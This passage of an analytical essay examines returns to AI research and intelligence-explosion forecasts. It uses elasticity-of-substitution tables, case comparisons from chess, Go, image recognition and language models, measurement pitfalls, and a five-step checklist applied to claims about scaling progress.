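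*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that global research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. According to the paper, once AI labour rivals human labour, a century of technological progress could take less than a decade. It also predicts that fields that can rely on reasoning or simulation will speed up more than those that need slow or expensive experiments.

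AI research needs experiments as well as labour, and most research compute goes to experiments. The effect of unlimited labour therefore depends on how easily labour can replace experimental compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when two inputs have to be used together. The table uses their standard formula, with computing power fixed and labour assumed to start at a third of research costs.

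| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 2 times the labour | With 10 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (labour replaces computers poorly) | 1.20 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 2 (labour replaces computers well) | 1.30 | 3.0 | 126 |

The three cases give almost identical results with twice the labour, but with a thousand times as much, they range from a 50% gain to a more than hundredfold gain. Data from a period when labour and computing power grew together can therefore fit all three about equally well, even though they imply very different futures.

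Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from changes in their relative price at leading laboratories, but the findings were inconclusive. The answer depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, a fixed stock of chips supports fewer experiments as models grow, and additional researchers would have to wait for computing time.

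Ho and Whitfill (2025) responded with *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues describe an ideal test in which research teams would receive randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. They admit this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

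One small experiment suggests that more AI labour soon stops helping. METR gave AI agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human improvements had taken about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on one heavily optimised task, so it is weak evidence of how they would do in a newer area.

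Uneven abilities could also stall a loop after early gains. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient would raise overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and even an infinite improvement would just double it. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, because AI helps most where people can check results easily. For the same reason, they think acceleration could come first in narrow abilities such as optimising code and only later, or not at all, in the broader abilities that matter to the economy.

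Algorithms' dependence on scale would also limit AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this dependence may be partly a result of what researchers have looked for. Laboratories whose computing power grows every year have little reason to search for methods that suit small runs, but researchers with fixed resources might find some.

Forecasts are similarly uncertain. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His figure is higher partly because such a system could exist without tripling the speed of progress.

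Laboratories can also increase their computing power. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can make up for a core loop that is too weak on its own. The economic loop is much slower, because companies have to build data centres and find electricity for them. It also depends on public consent, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

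## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Forecasts of self-improving AI depend on the returns to research, r, but the evidence on r comes from very different cases. The table compares eight of them. An empty cell means the evidence is insufficient to fill it.

| Case | Input and its growth | Output and its growth | Estimated r | Rising difficulty (β above 0) | Crowding (λ below 1) | Lagging growth (r below 1) |
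|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field as a whole | American computing power, doubling every 2 years | Papers, doubling every 10 years; benchmark index, every 2.5–3 years | | | | Yes, against computing power alone |
| Government programmes | Federal AI research, up 2.6-fold from 1984 to 1988 | | | | | |
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests, 23% a year | Efficiency, 55% a year | 0.83 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
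| Speech recognition | ARPA's programme, constant at $3 million a year | A system that met its targets in 1976 | | | | |
| Image recognition | Authors, doubling every 13 months | Efficiency, doubling every 9 months | 1.4 | | Probably | Unclear |
| Language models | Research effort, about threefold a year | Efficiency, about threefold a year | 1 | | | Unclear |
| Frontier models since 2024 | Research effort, about threefold a year | ECI, 15 points a year; efficiency, perhaps tenfold | 2.1 | | | No, if efficiency grew tenfold |
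| Commercial spending | Anthropic's research computing, 4.9-fold in a year | Anthropic's revenue, 14-fold in a year | | | | |

Stockfish is the only case with a usable estimate of rising difficulty. Erdil and colleagues also estimated β for image recognition, with a median of 0.99 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.22 to 4.05. But they assumed that β was positive, so this estimate cannot show that progress became harder.

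The evidence for crowding in image recognition comes from one paper. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) estimates that 1 per cent more computing power raises research output in image classification by 0.11 to 0.14 per cent, and that 1 per cent more human capital (researchers and their skills) raises it by 0.25 to 0.35 per cent. Doubling both would raise output by only 28 to 40 per cent, which is crowding if "output" means the pace of progress.

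Each study counts effort differently, so the values of r cannot be used to rank the fields. Counting tests in one case and authors in another can change r as much as a real difference in returns can.

### Steady gains from exponential inputs

In chess, Go, image recognition and language modelling, each further step took a multiple of the previous computing power, but for different reasons. A chess program has to examine exponentially more positions to look further ahead, while a statistical model needs at least four times the data to halve its error. In weather forecasting, which Thompson and colleagues studied alongside chess, making a model's grid twice as fine in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. The leading European forecasting centre refined its grid from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by this rule takes about 13,000 times as much computation.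 Since such different problems show the same pattern, the pattern is weak evidence that AI researchers in particular are running out of ideas.

The pattern could be partly due to the scales, because chess ratings are logarithmic and make exponential progress look steady. Errors in temperature forecasts do not have this problem because they are measured in degrees. The American weather service's average error in forecasting temperature three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while its computing power grew by about 50 per cent a year.

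Even this record does not show what further computing power would achieve. A straight line, in which the error falls by 0.33 °F with each tenfold increase in computing power, explains 94 per cent of the variation, and a curve in which the error falls by a constant percentage explains 92 per cent. After nine more tenfold increases, the error would be almost zero on the straight line but about 1.4 °F on the curve.

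### How much cheap computing contributed

Falling computing prices made much of this growth affordable. Thompson and colleagues estimate from the cost of actual systems that computing per dollar rose by about 48 per cent a year for chess and 117 per cent for Go, if their percentages are read as growth rates. The computing power that programs used grew more slowly, by 38 and 95 per cent a year. Cheaper hardware therefore roughly offset the cost of this growth over the long run, although costs rose steeply before the famous matches. For language models, by contrast, the cost of a leading training run has risen 2.4-fold a year.

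Computers can contribute a lot to progress even if their elasticity is low, because their numbers and speed grow so fast. Suppose computing power for image classification doubled every six months, as it did for leading AI systems in general, and the number of researchers doubled every 13 months. With the elasticities from *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, computers would account for almost half of the growth in research output.

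This calculation assumes that computers and methods contribute separately. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which they do not:

C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose an AI system's ability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, measured in comparable units. Doubling both quadruples ability. If compute stays fixed, better algorithms help only until efficiency equals compute. In such a field, it would be misleading to ask what share of progress came from computers, because neither input could have produced much progress alone.

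### Plateaus and changes of method

In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later, after two changes of method. From 2006, Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by sampling many possible continuations, and AlphaGo combined this with neural networks. Someone forecasting from the older programs could not have anticipated either change.

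Stockfish made a similar jump when its developers added a neural network in 2020. Erdil and colleagues chose a statistical model that allows for jumps, but jumps this large were still uncommon in their simulations. An estimate of β from the years between such jumps shows how quickly improvements to one method run out, and can make it look as if little progress is left in a field shortly before a better method arrives.

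A plateau does not mean that a breakthrough is coming. About half of the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson examined had improved little or not at all. Histories of AI tend to emphasise the plateaus that ended, such as the one in speech recognition in the 2000s.

### Tests that wear out

Most AI benchmarks eventually stop being useful. Douglas and Verstyuk cite MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which modern models achieve perfect scores. Researchers then move to a harder test, and the measured trend depends on how they connect the old results to the new ones. For example, GPT-5's measured advance over GPT-4 more than doubled when METR changed its tasks.

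Researchers prefer tests that are difficult but not hopeless for current systems. Because scores follow an S-shaped curve, this choice alone can make progress appear to speed up and then slow down, even if ability rises at a constant rate.

The time a model series takes to get from, say, 12 to 88 per cent on a test is more informative than the shape of the curve. If that range covers 20 ECI points, the series takes 29 months to cross it when ability rises by 8.3 points a year and 16 months when it rises by 15. The comparison works only if the tests are equally steep and their designers chose them at the same stage.

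### Different goals and different judges

The goal in chess has stayed the same since the 1950s, so progress is easy to compare across decades. Chess also gave developers a natural point to stop spending. The leading chess computers cost less after Deep Blue's victory, when there was less reason to pay for further gains. Language models have no such endpoint, because developers can use any savings to attempt harder tasks. The direction of budgets in the two fields is therefore poor evidence of which has better returns.

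Governments judged their programmes largely by what researchers had promised. Companies can point to revenue, but Cunningham and colleagues note that AI laboratories' budgets depend mostly on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. Disappointed investors could therefore cut research funding even if research productivity had not changed, much as disappointed governments did before the AI winters.

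Many of the remaining differences come from the unit used to measure input. Returns per operation diminish steeply in most of these cases, but returns per dollar have diminished less because operations became cheaper. Returns per researcher depend on who counts as a researcher.

Measures of output need just as much care. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported that chip researchers had become 18 times less effective at generating economic value. But the 18-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues found was in percentage growth per researcher, not in economic value.

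### Money follows success

Progress attracts effort as well as resulting from it, but estimates of returns usually treat effort only as the cause. The developers of the Go program MoGo adopted Monte Carlo tree search and then, in 2008, moved to supercomputers because beating a professional had begun to seem possible. In image recognition, much of the growth in the number of authors came after AlexNet, which needed only two graphics processors. Even if the researchers who joined after AlexNet had contributed nothing, dividing the growth rates would still have given a positive r.

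Thompson and colleagues argue that rising spending is evidence that computing power improves results, since the owners of these systems could otherwise have bought cheaper machines. The spending shows what the owners believed, but they might have spent as much if a new method had made success likely and extra computing had helped little. The engineers' experiments are better evidence because they vary computing power while keeping the method fixed.

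Economists often deal with this problem by finding an instrument, an outside event that affects progress only by changing effort. Erdil and colleagues could not find a convincing one for chess. Government funding offers two candidates, because Congress restricted military research during the Vietnam War and cut general budgets in 1986 and 1987, both for reasons unrelated to AI's results. However, the surviving records contain no yearly measure of what the affected programmes produced. The wartime restriction also changed which subjects researchers worked on, so it would be an imperfect instrument even with such a measure.

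### Failures outside the record

Abandoned research is often missing from the data. For example, the author count for image recognition leaves out people who spent the same years trying to improve computer vision without deep learning, even though their work was part of the effort it took to find out which approach was best.

Leaving out failures always makes the average return look too high, but it biases r only if the missing share of effort changes over time. If a study always records a tenth of total effort, its estimate of effort's growth rate is still correct. Suppose recorded effort doubles every year for ten years while its share of the total falls from a half to a tenth. Recorded effort then grows about 1,000-fold and total effort about 5,000-fold, so an r that appears to be 1 is actually 0.81.

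### Separating difficulty from crowding

Smooth exponential growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β, but a sudden change in effort would provide information about λ itself. If effort halved overnight, progress would slow by 16 per cent with a λ of 0.25 and by half with a λ of 1, even if r was the same in both cases.

Stockfish's testing effort varied irregularly enough to allow fairly precise estimates. Erdil and colleagues estimate β at 0.48 (standard error 0.07) and λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08). For the American economy, where effort and productivity rose together much more smoothly, the standard errors are 2.5 for β and 0.8 for λ. A longer record would not necessarily make estimates for language models more precise if their inputs kept growing at a steady rate.

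### A procedure for judging new claims

These problems suggest five checks for any claim about AI's returns:

1. Name the input. Check whether it includes experiments, failed projects and work in other industries.
2. Name the output and its scale. Erdil and colleagues compare two studies that put China's productivity growth after 1978 at 3.6 per cent a year and at about zero, because they used different estimates of the country's economic output.
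3. Fix the dates before looking at the results. When Erdil and colleagues split the chess record to test their model, they chose the cut-off so that the part used for fitting would include the jump of 2020. They explain their reasons, but the choice shows how much a single event can affect such a test.
4. Deflate spending by the right price. The growth of research effort is the growth of spending minus the growth of input prices. At the rates for chess and Go, computing per dollar would rise 50-fold or 2,300-fold in a decade, so a general price index for computers can be badly wrong.
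5. Repeat the calculation in a different unit. If the conclusion changes, the claim should state which unit it depends on.

For the fourth step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories build their own price index. Suppose a laboratory doubles its budget and spends a third of it on staff and the rest on computing. If pay rises by 20 per cent and the price of computing falls by 30 per cent, its research effort grows about 2.4-fold. Adjusting for pay alone would give only 1.7-fold and make the return look better than it was.

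The next table applies the procedure to the November 2024 claim that scaling had hit a wall and to Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up in 2024.

| Check | Scaling hit a wall | Progress sped up by 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pretraining compute, which OpenAI did not publish for GPT-4.5 | None |
| Output | Gains smaller than developers had hoped | ECI points per year |
| Dates | GPT-4.5 looks strong next to GPT-4 and weak next to o1 | Epoch AI chose the date that fitted best, 8 April 2024 |
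| Price | Reinforcement learning was the cheaper way to improve models | Some of the gains came with higher running costs |
| Different unit | GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4 equals nearly 20 times the effective compute | Time horizons also sped up, but WeirdML scores did not |

The claim that progress had hit a wall fails mainly because it measures output against developers' hopes, which are no better a baseline than the promises that preceded the AI winters. GPT-4.5 made a substantial gain on a fixed scale. The narrower claim that pretraining had become a worse investment than reinforcement learning passes all five checks.

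Epoch AI's finding is better supported as a claim about output than as a claim about returns. Choosing the best-fitting date can exaggerate a change, but progress also appears faster when reasoning models are separated from earlier ones, which requires no choice of date. The finding does not show that returns improved, because research effort may have sped up too, and testing that would require the laboratories' figures for experimental compute before and after the change.
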